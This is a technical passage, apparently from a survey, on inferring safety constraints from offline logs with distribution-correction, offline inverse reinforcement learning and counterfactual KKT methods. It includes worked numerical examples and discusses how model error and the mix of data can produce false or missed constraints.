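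Every remaining term is an average over the log. The first states of the trajectories stand in for μ₀, the records stand in for d, and the next state in each record stands in for p. *DexDICE* (2026) attributes the appeal of distribution correction estimation (DICE) methods to their avoiding step-by-step modelling of the dynamics and having convex, tractable duals. The duals are convex when v(s) is a table with one multiplier per state. Large problems need a neural network for v(s) instead, and training it is not guaranteed to be a convex problem.

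*COptiDICE* (2022) uses a similar derivation for offline constrained reinforcement learning, where the designer supplies the cost. Its dual solution gives the ratio between the best permitted policy's occupancy and the log's. Because estimates from a finite log contain errors, the method also replaces the estimated cost with an upper bound. It finds this bound by searching for an unfavourable distribution that stays close to the log and satisfies the Bellman flow condition. This search also needs only logged samples. The bound guards against sampling error in a given cost, but an inferred cost can also be wrong because the log doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

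Random environments add a further difficulty because each record contains only one next state, whereas e(s, a) needs the average over all possible next states. Suppose a dose leaves the patient either 2 better or 2 worse than expected, with equal probability, and β is 1. The average advantage is 0, so the dose should have a ratio of 1. Taking the exponential of each outcome and then averaging gives (e² + e⁻²)/2, or about 3.8. This makes the dose look better than it is, because the exponential rises far more for a good outcome than it falls for a bad one. Averaging the advantage over similar records before taking the exponential reduces the error, but only if there are enough of them.

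### The four routes with a penalty of weight 1

In the four-route example, the log contains routes A, B and C but not D, and the expert always takes B. We can treat the choice as a single decision whose reward is the route's return. The flow condition then only requires the routes' shares to sum to one, so a single multiplier v is enough. With a KL penalty of weight 1, each route's density ratio is exp(return − v), so its share of the solution is proportional to its logged share times exp(return). The shares sum to one when v is about 7.75.

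| Route | Return | Share of the log | Density ratio | Share of the solution | Expert's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2% | 9.5 | 19% | 0% |
| B | 8 | 58% | 1.3 | 74% | 100% |
| C | 6 | 40% | 0.17 | 7% | 0% |
| D | 9 | 0% | none | 0% | 0% |

This solution has a mean return of 8.24, above the expert's 8, so it is a superior distribution and must contain a violation. The log's mean return is only 7.24.

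The penalty keeps the solution from putting all its weight on A. Taking A every time would return 10 but incur a penalty of ln 50, or 3.9, because A is rare in the log. The net score would be 6.1, worse than leaving the log as it is. The solution in the table incurs a penalty of 0.49 and scores 7.75. A stronger penalty would keep the solution closer to the log and could pull its mean return below the expert's, a problem examined in a later section.

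Route D has no density ratio because its logged share is zero, and no choice of β changes this. The method can only reweight what people did, so d1 stays open although it is forbidden.

### From density ratios to a cost function

In the final step, Liu and colleagues require every superior distribution to contain at least one state-action pair with positive cost, and the method may choose only pairs that the expert data do not cover. Forbidding every pair that appears in the solution but not in the expert data would forbid too much. Here it would rule out a1, a2, c1 and c2, although the cells on C are harmless and C does not contribute to the solution's high return, since it earns less than B.

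C appears in the solution only because a KL penalty never reduces a logged route's share to zero. If the method forbade only c1, the single solution in the table would satisfy the rule. But solving again without C would give 20% A and 80% B, with a mean return of 8.41, which still beats the expert. If the method instead forbade a cell on A, the new solution would be 91% B and 9% C, with a mean return of 7.83, so the search could stop. A cost is therefore necessary on A but not on C.

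The density ratios show this without solving again. The optimisation multiplied A's share by more than nine and cut C's to about a sixth. A method that raises the cost only where the ratio exceeds 1 and the expert does not go would forbid A and leave C alone. This filter is useful but is not a test for violations, because the ratio exceeds 1 once the return passes 7.75, which is below the expert's return of 8. For example, a permitted but rarely logged route with a return of 7.9 would have a ratio of about 1.2, so the filter would wrongly forbid it.

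#### Sparsity

Quan and colleagues encourage sparsity because they want constraints that transfer to other tasks. In a simplified version of their idea, each cell has a cost between 0 and 1. The method chooses the costs to maximize a sum over cells, where each cell contributes its cost times the solution's share minus the expert's share, less a fixed penalty per unit of cost. If each route divides its share equally between its two cells, the difference in shares is 0.094 for each cell on A and 0.035 for each cell on C. With a penalty of 0.05, the method forbids the cells on A but not those on C. An agent with this cost function could still use C in a new task where C returns 12.

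The result depends heavily on the size and form of the charge. Below about 0.035 the method would forbid C too, and above about 0.095 it would forbid nothing. If the charge grew with the square of the cost, the cells on A would have about 2.7 times the cost of those on C, but the costs on C would still be positive. A hard constraint forbids any cell with a positive cost, so someone would also have to choose a cut-off. Sparsity doesn't identify which cell on A is the true constraint either. Both cells have the same share, so this version forbids both, although only a2 is the true constraint.

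#### Discounting

Quan and colleagues also discount both the learned and the observed distributions, aiming for unbiased estimates. An occupancy measure weights a step at time t in proportion to γᵗ, but sampling uniformly from a log gives every step the same weight. Comparing a discounted distribution with an undiscounted one therefore makes them look different even when the underlying behavior is the same.

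Suppose the learned policy behaves exactly like the expert, every trajectory lasts 100 steps and γ is 0.99. Every density ratio between them should be 1. But if only the policy's occupancy includes the discount, the ratio is about 1.58 at the first step and falls to 0.58 at the last. The method would overestimate how often the policy visits early states relative to the expert, and raise the cost there. In hospital data, it might penalise the first treatments after admission just because they come first. Weighting each logged record by γᵗ removes the mismatch, if the log includes the time of each step.

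Even with both sides discounted, the comparison gives earlier steps more weight. With γ at 0.9, a1 has a larger share of the solution than a2, 0.099 against 0.090, because the agent reaches it sooner. With a sparsity penalty of 0.095, the simple version would forbid only a1, which is the wrong cell. That constraint would block route A for the current task but fail in any task that enters the route at a2.

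### The reported experiments

The experiments use a grid world, a maze through which the learner steers a point, and simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo. The grid-world comparison includes ReCOIL-V, an offline imitation method. One MuJoCo task uses a four-legged "ant" with a speed limit. In an earlier version that Liu and colleagues describe, the learner observes 113 numbers, controls 8 joints and must infer a speed limit of 0.5. Other tasks in that benchmark forbid part of the track or limit the angle of a leg.

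Quan and colleagues report that ICSDICE outperformed the other methods, recovered the constraints accurately and handled high-dimensional environments. In simulated tasks, experimenters can check recovery by comparing the learned constraint with the one they wrote, but a hospital log has no known constraint to compare with.

The tasks also suit the method in ways that a real log may not. Their reward is known exactly, which removes the risk of mistaking a missing part of the reward for a constraint. Many of their constraints are thresholds on a single quantity, such as position or speed. A neural network trained on violations on one side of a threshold and expert behaviour on the other can generalise fairly well to unseen cases. Learning a dose limit that varies with a patient's kidney function and earlier treatment would require violations from many kinds of patient. Zhang and colleagues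 later ran their own comparison with ICSDICE, described in the section on learned dynamics models.

### Limits of the method

Liu and colleagues describe the current limitations of ICSDICE in a survey published in a journal in January 2025. Guiliang Liu is an author of both the survey and the ICSDICE paper. They write that the method learns hard constraints but leaves soft ones unresolved, and that its performance is unstable and highly sensitive to the hyperparameters and the choice of divergence. They also report that the proportions of expert, violating, and permitted but suboptimal trajectories in the log significantly affect the results.

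The method is restricted to hard constraints because its rule assigns cost only to state-action pairs that the expert avoids. A policy can exceed a budget without visiting any such pair, as in the risky junction example, and the rule then assigns no cost. A soft version would have to compare how often the policy and the expert visit the same pair, and would also need the budget as an input.

The choice of divergence affects the result. If we repeat the four-route calculation with a chi-squared penalty, f(w) = ½(w − 1)², again with weight 1, the density ratio becomes 1 + e/β, or zero where that would be negative. The ratio is 3.6 for A, 1.6 for B and exactly 0 for C. The solution is 7% A and 93% B, with a mean return of 8.14. This is also a superior distribution, but it excludes C, so even the crude comparison with the expert would forbid only A. Chi-squared is not always the better choice,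 because it also gives A less than half the share that KL does, which leaves a weaker signal when violations are rare or the sparsity charge is high. With the charge of 0.05 from the earlier example, each cell on A would have a difference of 0.036, and the method would forbid nothing.

The mix of data matters just as much. With the KL penalty at weight 1, trips along A raise the solution's mean return and trips along C lower it, so the mean exceeds 8 only if the log has at least one trip along A for every e⁴ (about 55) along C. Trips along B do not affect this condition because they return exactly 8. Adding thousands of expert trajectories to the log therefore does not help the solution beat the expert, and adding poor but legal trajectories can hide a violation that was visible before.

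Chance alone can also make the results unstable. A log of 200 trips contains about 80 along C, so it needs at least two along A. With fewer, the solution earns less than the expert, and the method has no superior distribution from which to infer a constraint. A source that takes A on 2% of trips will produce fewer than two in about 9% of such logs. Even in a typical log, only four of the 200 trips follow A, yet they make up 19% of the solution. If the reward on one of them is wrong, the inferred constraint may be wrong too.

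Anyone who runs the method should therefore check the solution's mean return before examining the cost function. If that return does not exceed the expert's by more than the estimation error, any cost reflects the settings and not the data. Counting the trajectories that supply most of the weight in a forbidden region also helps. Rerunning the method on random subsets of trajectories, with several values of β and at least two divergences, shows which prohibitions recur. A prohibition that appears in only a few runs deserves little trust. Agreement between runs does not prove a prohibition correct, however, since every run could use the same wrong reward.

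### Later work on these limits

Research from 2025 and 2026 has made progress on parts of the problem but has not removed the limits of ICSDICE. Hard constraints remain the norm, and Zhang and colleagues also define their problem so that the expert satisfies the constraint at every step with probability 1. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* handles cost limits and reports accurate cost estimation and state-of-the-art results on DSRL, a benchmark for offline constrained reinforcement learning, but the designer supplies the cost it evaluates. A table in *DexDICE* compares seven DICE methods, and only ICSDICE infers its cost. *COptiDICE*, the only other method in the table with a cost constraint, takes the true cost as given.

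Work on imitation learning has addressed the mix of data more directly. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* argues that existing DICE methods in that field either assume strict coverage or add a penalty that ties the policy to the dataset, and that both limit performance. It proposes ReDICE to address these issues. However, ReDICE aims to match the expert's visits using suboptimal data as an aid, while ICSDICE needs behaviour that outperforms the expert. A better way of giving poor trajectories less weight might help ICSDICE with a log made up mostly of trips along C, but someone would have to show that it keeps the few along A.

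Zhang and colleagues avoid the question of proportions because their log contains only expert data, but their result depends on a learned model of the dynamics. To address the instability, Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing more stable and robust techniques from offline inverse reinforcement learning, which does not need a separate search for superior distributions.

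## Inferring the constraint with offline inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) compares the expert with the learner's current policy, so it needs no separate search for a superior distribution. To infer a constraint with IRL, we keep the known reward r and learn only a term to subtract from it that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows when this simpler problem is equivalent to ICRL.

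### Why the multiplier is redundant

Let J(π, f) be the expected total of a function f under policy π, and let π_E be the expert's policy. Kim and colleagues, whose multi-task method appeared earlier, treat ICRL as a game with three players. For a single task, the objective is:

max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

The policy player picks the policy with the highest penalised return. The difference is then at most zero, and it equals zero only if no policy beats the expert under the penalised reward. The other two players choose the cost function c and the multiplier λ to bring the difference as close to zero as they can. Rearranging the objective shows what λ does:

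J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) + λ [ J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) ]

The expert's own total cost is the budget, and λ penalises any policy that exceeds it. The optimisation requires three nested loops, with a constrained reinforcement-learning problem inside the search for a cost function.

However, λ and c appear in the objective only as a product. If the class of cost functions contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members, then λc is itself a member, and we can fix λ at 1 without losing any possible penalty:

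max over c, min over π: J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c)

In the four-route example, a cost of 0.5 on a2 and d1 with a multiplier of 6 subtracts 3 from the scores of routes A and D. A then scores 7 and D scores 6, so the expert's route B is best with 8. A cost of 3 with no multiplier gives the same scores. But a network whose output cannot exceed 1, like the one Anwar and colleagues used, needs the multiplier. Without it, even the maximum cost of 1 on a2 would leave A with a score of 9, still above B's 8.

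By the first part of Theorem 4.1 in the paper, the two objectives have the same value for a given expert and reward if the cost functions form a convex cone, meaning that sums and non-negative multiples of functions in the class also belong to it. The second part connects this to ordinary IRL, where the reward player responds to the policy rather than the reverse. This result requires that the set of policies is compact, and that rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same fixed features, with any weights allowed. Every solution of the IRL problem, with the known reward subtracted from each candidate function, then also solves the ICRL problem.

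The weights can be negative, so the second part allows negative costs, which the usual constrained Markov decision process does not. A convex cone is also unbounded, so Kim and colleagues' guarantees, which require a compact class, no longer apply. Hugessen and colleagues accept this because those guarantees often fail for neural networks anyway.

### Practical changes and online experiments

The simplest version in the paper, IRL-Base, clips the network's output to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards. Clipping prevents negative costs, so costs can only discourage behaviour, but it technically breaks the cone condition, and the network can stop learning where its output reaches a limit. The alternative uses a leaky ReLU, an activation function that shrinks negative outputs without removing them, and penalises the squared cost of the expert's state-action pairs. This penalty pushes the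 cost of those pairs towards zero while allowing it to grow elsewhere.

The other two changes concern the policy. The reward stays fixed during training but the cost changes, so Hugessen and colleagues estimate their long-run values with separate networks, called critics, and subtract the cost estimate from the reward estimate. They also periodically reset the last layer of the policy's network, because early training on a nearly empty cost function can leave it stuck near the unconstrained policy. When they combine resets with separate critics, they reset only the cost critic.

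They tested these changes on five simulated robots from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, most of which have a limit on horizontal position. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 5 million environment steps per run. The main baseline was MECL, the benchmark's implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method. They measured the share of episodes with a violation and the feasible reward, which is the reward earned before the first violation. They summarised each measure with four statistics and 95% confidence intervals.

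IRL-Base had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three of the four statistics. IRL-Plus, which includes all the changes except clipping, also earned significantly more feasible reward than MECL on all four. Most of its gain over IRL-Base came from replacing clipping with the penalty on expert costs. Separate critics and resets did not help individually and helped only slightly together. On one robot, Hugessen and colleagues also used expert data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained violations. Both methods kept violations near zero, and IRL-Plus earned significantly more feasible reward than MECL only in the 20% case.

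The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the multiplier, because IRL-Plus trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC) and MECL uses PPO. When the group rebuilt MECL with SAC, it performed poorly under all six settings they tried. The results support the group's conclusion that IRL can compete with ICRL, but they do not show that the multiplier does harm. Every experiment was online. The group only proposes offline use, and suggests adapting existing offline IRL methods for it.

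### Replacing the learner's rollouts

As in the online loop, each cost update compares the expert's state-action pairs with the learner's. The log supplies the expert's pairs, but the learner's pairs come from rollouts, which are fresh trajectories of a policy that changes every round. Offline IRL methods replace these rollouts in several ways. They were designed to infer a whole reward, but we can adapt them by writing that reward as r − c and learning only c.

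Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids rollouts altogether. It learns action values Q(s, a) and assumes that the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). The value of a state is then V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a), and we can work backwards from the values to the cost:

c(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − Q(s, a)

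The learner's expected total, including a bonus for randomness, equals the average of V over the starting states, which are in the log. Expert transitions are therefore enough to train the policy. V depends on every available action, so training lowers the value of route D even though D never appears in the log. The policy avoids D, but we cannot compute D's cost because the formula depends on where D leads.

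Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that methods of this kind can assign badly wrong rewards outside the expert data. Their method, *CLARE*, adds lower-quality data, learns a dynamics model from all the records, and simulates the learner's rollouts in it. It lowers the reward on simulated state-action pairs and raises it on expert pairs. If the model's uncertainty about an expert pair exceeds a threshold u, CLARE removes that pair's weight and spreads it over the pairs that the model predicts well, whether or not they came from the expert.

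Spreading the weight is risky for constraint inference because the lower-quality data may contain violations. For example, if the model is unreliable for half the expert's records, and the forbidden route A makes up 2% of the reliable records, the behaviour CLARE aims to match includes route A on 1% of trips.

CLARE needs a model that is accurate in the states its learned policy visits. Its bound on the return lost relative to the expert includes the average model error multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ). When the discount factor γ is 0.99, this multiplier is 198, so an average error of 0.01 adds 1.98 to the bound. The largest possible loss on the same scale is 2, so the bound is too loose to certify a policy, though it is useful for designing the method.

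Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, also simulate the learner in a learned model. Their method, Offline ML-IRL, looks for the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely, assuming the expert maximises this reward minus a penalty for model uncertainty. They prove that the transition data need to cover only the state-action pairs that the expert visits. Their guarantee is for reproducing the expert's policy, not identifying the reward, so it is consistent with the earlier result that such data cannot determine the feasible set.

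The uncertainty penalty can also hide the fact that a constraint is missing from the learned cost function. Suppose the model predicts D's return of 9 correctly but with high uncertainty. Without a penalty, the simulated learner would be about 2.7 times as likely to take D as B. A penalty of 3 reduces that ratio to 0.14, which greatly weakens the training signal for putting a cost on D. If someone later reuses the cost function without the penalty, D may look permitted.

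| Method | Substitute for rollouts | Coverage it assumes | Risk for constraint inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | average value of the starting states | expert transitions | no computable cost for unlogged actions |
| CLARE | simulation, with extra weight on well-modelled records | expert and diverse data, with an accurate model where the learner goes | rewards logged violations |
| Offline ML-IRL | simulation with an uncertainty penalty | transitions for every pair the expert visits | the penalty takes the place of a cost |

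The published comparisons depend heavily on the mix of data. With 5,000 expert records and 5,000 random ones on a simulated walking robot, Yue and colleagues report a score of 2,874 for CLARE, 257 for IQ-Learn and 18 for plain imitation. In their test on the half-cheetah robot, with an equal mix of expert and medium-quality data, CLARE scored 4,889. Zeng and colleagues measured only 623 for CLARE on the half-cheetah with 5,000 expert demonstrations and a separate transition dataset, while their own method, Offline ML-IRL, reached 11,231 and the expert 12,175. They say CLARE scored low because it imitates the whole dataset when expert data make up a small part of it. Offline ML-IRL was best in six of their nine comparisons but in none of the three on the hopper robot. None of these tasks contains a hidden constraint, so the scores measure how well each method imitates, not whether it would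 find a constraint.

Newer methods are mostly simpler. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) avoids explicit policy optimisation and uses conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions outside the data. Like the uncertainty penalty, this could hide a missing constraint. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) removes the alternation between reward and policy updates and trains fully offline. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers a distribution of rewards instead of an average, which may suit experts who avoid rare bad outcomes. Kim and colleagues' method for imperfect demonstrators also has an offline neural version. All four methods infer rewards, so they would still need to be adapted and tested for constraints.

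### A Q-learning method that still acts in the environment

Papadopoulos and Vouros, who learn a policy without recovering a cost function, object to judging whole trajectories, as Anwar and colleagues do by multiplying the estimated safety of every step. A trajectory of 100 steps, each rated 99% safe, would get a score of only 37%. Their method, SafeQIL, works on individual steps. It maximises the sum of Q(s, a) over the demonstrated pairs, subject to a condition on every state outside the demonstrations:

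Q(s, a) ≤ the lowest Q among demonstrated pairs

The condition has to hold only on average. A classifier estimates the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrations. As that probability rises, the state's value depends more on the task reward and less on a penalty equal to the logarithm of the probability. In practice, SafeQIL replaces the single lowest Q with a bound taken from the most similar demonstrated state. The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, normally the least similar one, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the published code.

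SafeQIL is an online method. At every training step it acts in the environment and stores the result, then learns from these records and the demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations each and three random seeds. They compared it with several methods, including VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over constraints. The table gives average reward and safety cost per episode.

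| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Unconstrained SAC | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within a boundary | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost of unconstrained SAC by 30% to 92%, but its policies still incurred some cost, so they would not satisfy a hard constraint. The humans incurred no cost and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks.

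More demonstrations generally made the results worse. With eight times as many demonstrations on the goal task, SafeQIL's average cost plus one standard deviation rose slightly above that of unconstrained SAC. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's habits changed between recording sessions, so the data showed conflicting actions in similar states. A hospital log that pools many physicians' decisions over several years could have the same problem.

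An offline version could replace the stored interactions with non-expert trajectories. The classifier would then penalise every state that only non-experts visited, including the harmless cells on route C, and the policy could not visit those states to check whether they are harmful.

### When a learned penalty is not a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues argue that their simplification loses nothing when the task changes, because the learned cost can be used as a constraint with a new multiplier. This is true if the cost is never negative and is zero for the expert. A fixed penalty can fail when the reward changes, as in the earlier example of the two paths. The same cost still works as a constraint with a budget of zero, because the multiplier rises until the penalty for the forbidden route outweighs the extra reward from taking it.

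If costs can be negative, IRL can also explain the expert's choice by giving route B a bonus. A total cost of −3 raises B's score to 11, above A's 10, without forbidding any route. If we treat this cost as a constraint and use the expert's −3 as the budget, only B satisfies it, so an agent could not take C even if C returned 12. Setting negative costs to zero after training would not help, because every route would then have zero cost. The cost has to stay non-negative during training.

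A soft constraint causes a different problem, because a fixed penalty may not keep the policy within budget in a new task. In the earlier example, the expert crosses the risky junction on 10% of trips, the most its budget allows. A penalty can reproduce this share if the policy chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of their value. But if crossing becomes worth 2 more in a new task, the share rises to 45% with the same penalty, while a budget would keep it at 10%. To reuse the cost, we need to keep the expert's total cost as the budget and solve for the multiplier again.

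Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the group behind CLARE), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare learning a correction to the reward with learning a cost function. They find that the correction has lower complexity but generalises less well to new environments. Even a properly learned constraint may not transfer to new dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) identifies the learned constraint with the set of states from which the agent can no longer avoid failure. For a car, this set includes positions too close to a wall to brake in time, so better brakes would change the set.

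Like any method that only maximises likelihood, this approach also tends towards the pessimistic constraint. The learner's policy still takes C occasionally and the expert never does, so training keeps raising C's cost. The penalty on expert costs does not prevent this because it applies only to pairs the expert visits. Preventing it would require a sparsity penalty like the one in ICSDICE, or a rule that leaves pairs with no reward advantage at zero cost.

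Distribution correction is the better choice when the log contains enough high-return violations, because it can then infer prohibitions from recorded rewards that the expert gave up. Offline IRL is worth trying when the log has too few such violations for a reweighted solution to beat the expert, particularly if a trustworthy dynamics model is available. Before reusing a cost function learned by offline IRL as a constraint, the analyst should check each forbidden region for evidence that entering it would have earned more than the expert did.

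## Generating the missing unsafe behaviour with a learned dynamics model

If a log contains no violations, reweighting its records cannot produce any, but the analyst can simulate them. The analyst first uses the log to fit a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. They then test changes to the expert's actions in the model and keep those that would have earned more reward. If the expert is optimal, such a change must break the constraint somewhere, as Chou and colleagues argued for robots with known dynamics. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to learned dynamics with Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), a method that infers a constraint from expert data alone. KKT stands for the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test of whether a solution to a constrained problem is optimal.

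### How Counterfactual KKT works

The method assumes a hard constraint, a deterministic environment and a known reward function with known derivatives. It first trains a neural network f̂(s, a) on the expert's transitions to predict the next state, minimising the squared error. A second network, ĉ(s, a), represents the constraint and is positive for forbidden state-action pairs. It learns from the expert's actions and the simulated alternatives.

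An optimal expert gives up reward only when a constraint requires it, so the expert's own actions are evidence about the constraint. Suppose a robot earns 10v − v² for travelling at speed v, which peaks at v = 5, but the expert always drives at 3. The slope of the reward at 3 is 4, so going slightly faster would earn more reward, and a constraint must offset that slope. With c = v − 3, a multiplier λ of 4 does so. An expert who drives at 5 provides no such evidence, because the slope there is zero.

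CF-KKT applies this test to each logged transition through the expression

L = −r(s, a) + λ ĉ(s, a) + ν · [ f̂(s, a) − s′ ]

where the multipliers ν attach a price to the model's prediction of the next state. At an optimum, small changes in s and a should leave L unchanged, so the loss penalises the squared gradient of L. It also penalises positive costs on expert pairs, and any non-zero product of λ and ĉ, since a constraint pushes back only at its boundary. A last term penalises the size of ĉ, which keeps the network from placing every expert pair deep inside the permitted region. The method does not solve for λ but sets it to 100 times the sigmoid of ĉ, which gives 50 at the boundary and 0.7 at ĉ = −5.

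Strictly, ν should link each step to the next, because it carries an action's effect on later rewards. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the linked version, the loss overflowed on two of their five simulated robots and the returns collapsed on the others. CF-KKT therefore treats each transition separately, which makes it harder to tell an expert who slows down to earn a later reward from one who slows down because of a limit.

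To get evidence about states the expert never enters, the method samples windows of 24 consecutive expert steps and makes 64 altered versions of each window by adding random noise to the actions. It simulates each version in the learned model, starting from the window's first state. It also simulates the expert's original actions from the same state, so that errors common to both simulations cancel out.

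The noise in the robot experiments is large, with a standard deviation of 2 for actions that lie between −1 and 1. An action that starts at 0 ends up at one of the limits about 62% of the time. If the actions for all eight of the ant robot's joints start at 0, they all stay short of the limits in fewer than one step in 2,000. The simulations can therefore move away quickly from the demonstrations where they start.

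Twenty-four steps are too few to judge a change by, since a robot can gain speed now and fall over later. The score therefore includes an estimate V̂ of the final state's value:

Ĵ = Σₕ γʰ r(sₕ, aₕ) + γᴴ V̂(s_H), with H = 24

The method trains a third network, V̂, to predict the discounted reward that the expert went on to earn from each logged state. V̂ accounts for most of the score. For example, with γ at 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step in a long episode, the simulated steps contribute about 21 and V̂ contributes about 79.

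CF-KKT keeps an altered version if it scores higher than the expert's simulated actions. Each one it keeps adds a penalty to the loss:

( max{ 0, m − average of ĉ along the rollout } )²

The margin m is 1 for the robots and 2 for the mazes. The penalty depends on an average, so it raises the cost of every state along the rollout. If only 6 of the 24 states are forbidden, the cost of the other 18 also rises, unless the expert visits them or similar states. On route A of the four-route example, the method would probably forbid both cells.

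*Learning General Continuous Constraint from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) handles this ambiguity differently, using positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on labelled examples of one class and unlabelled examples of both. The demonstrated states are known to be safe, while states on potentially unsafe trajectories could be safe or unsafe. The method alternates between learning a policy and learning the constraint, so an offline user would have to run the policy inside a learned model.

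### When a higher score proves a violation

Lemma 1 in the paper justifies the selection rule for an ideal version of the score, which uses the true dynamics instead of the learned model and V\* instead of V̂. Let V\*(s) be the most reward that any permitted trajectory can earn from s in the time remaining, or −∞ if no permitted continuation exists. If an altered action sequence starts from a state on a globally optimal expert's trajectory and scores higher than the expert's actions, it violates the constraint within its H steps.

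Suppose, for contradiction, that the sequence violates no constraint. If no permitted continuation exists from its final state, its score is −∞, which cannot be higher than the expert's. If one exists, the H steps followed by the best continuation form a permitted trajectory that earns more reward than the rest of the expert's trajectory. The expert could then have done better by switching to it, which contradicts the expert's optimality.

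Zhang and colleagues do not expect these assumptions to hold exactly. Global optimality is a strong requirement, since an expert may drive one route perfectly without having chosen the best route. Such an expert satisfies the KKT conditions, but if a simulation found the better permitted route, that route would count as a violation. The experts in the maze experiments are not optimal either. A planner finds each path on a coarse grid and a simple controller follows it, but the reward depends on effort and on the distance to the goal at every step. A smoother drive through the same corridor could score higher without breaking any rule. An analyst who can bound the expert's shortfall from any state should therefore use that bound as the threshold instead of zero.

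The value estimate introduces a different error, because V̂ is finite everywhere. Suppose a car speeds up for 24 steps without breaking a rule but ends too close to a wall to brake. V\* gives the final state −∞, while V̂ is learned only from expert data and may assign it a high value because of the extra speed. CF-KKT would then put a cost on states that are still permitted but from which a crash is unavoidable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* describes this set, and a dynamics model that is wrong about braking misplaces the set's boundary.

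### False constraints from model error

A warehouse robot has to get past a storage rack. The reward is −1 per step, and the expert takes 10 steps to drive around the rack and 10 more to reach the goal. Nobody ever drove into the rack, so the log contains no collisions. A model fitted to that log predicts that a robot steering at the rack will pass straight through it in 4 steps. Without discounting, the scores are:

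| Action sequence | Reward over 4 steps | Value afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's actions | −4 | −16 | −20 |
| Shortcut in the learned model | −4 | −10 | −14 |
| Shortcut in reality | −4 | −20 | −24 |

In the model, the shortcut beats the expert by 6, so the method keeps it and raises the cost along it. In reality, the rack would stop the robot and leave it 4 worse off. Forbidding the inside of the rack is harmless because the robot can't go there. But the method also forbids the open floor that the path crosses beside the rack, where the expert had no reason to drive. If the next task is to pick an item from the rack, the false constraint rules out floor the robot needs.

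Errors in the other direction make the method miss real constraints. If the model predicts that route D returns 7 when the true figure is 9, D scores below the expert's 8, so the method does not mark it as forbidden.

Both kinds of error are most likely away from the demonstrations, where the method most needs the model. Expert data may not even reveal what an action does. Suppose a vehicle's next speed is v′ = v + a and the expert always brakes by half the current speed, so a = −v/2. Three models fit every record perfectly:

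| Model | Prediction at v = 2 with the expert's a = −1 | Prediction at v = 2 without braking |
|---|---|---|
| v′ = v/2 | 1 | 1 |
| v′ = v + a | 1 | 2 |
| v′ = 3v/2 + 2a | 1 | 3 |

Neither more data from the same expert nor a test on held-out expert data would separate them. Some variation in the expert's braking would, though a neural network fitted to slight variation can still be wrong about large changes. Errors also build up over a simulation. If each step enlarges the previous error by 10%, an error in the first step is almost ten times as large after 24 more steps.

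Selection makes this worse, for the same reason that unlogged actions look too good in Q-learning. Suppose all 64 altered versions of a window are permitted and each would really score 1 less than the expert. If the errors in the score differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 10 of the 64 will appear to beat the expert. The loss averages over the versions it keeps, so those 10 have as much total influence as 60 real violations would. CF-KKT could therefore infer a constraint when the expert had none. Running it on data from a task known to have no constraint would show how many prohibitions come from model error alone.

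Another check is to fit several models and keep only the simulations that beat the expert in all of them. This takes little compute, since one run of the experiments took 5 to 10 minutes on a single graphics card. But it can't catch an error that all the models share, and every model fitted to the warehouse log might allow driving through the rack. The analyst has to add known obstacles and physical limits by hand. Like the uncertainty penalty in Offline ML-IRL, discarding uncertain simulations can leave places like route D unconstrained.

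### Recovering a single threshold

Model error matters less when the analyst knows the constraint's form and lacks only one number, because the method then needs no simulated alternatives. Zhang and colleagues tested this case with one expert trajectory per task. They fitted the dynamics to that trajectory, then used a mixed-integer program to find the threshold at which it comes closest to satisfying the KKT conditions. On two tasks, they also trained a version of ICSDICE, Quan and colleagues' distribution-correction method, using the same constraint with one unknown number and additional suboptimal trajectories.

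| Task | Unknown number | True value | KKT estimate | ICSDICE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | squared radius of an obstacle | 0.04 | 0.0484 | not tested |
| Quadcopter | squared radius of an obstacle | 64 | 64 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | lowest permitted position | −3.0 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt | lowest permitted position | −3.0 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

Both methods are off by about one unit on BlockedAnt. The KKT estimate forbids almost a unit of permitted ground, which only reduces reward, whereas the ICSDICE estimate permits almost a unit of forbidden ground. Zhang and colleagues attribute their error to demonstrations that satisfy the KKT conditions less well than those in the other tasks.

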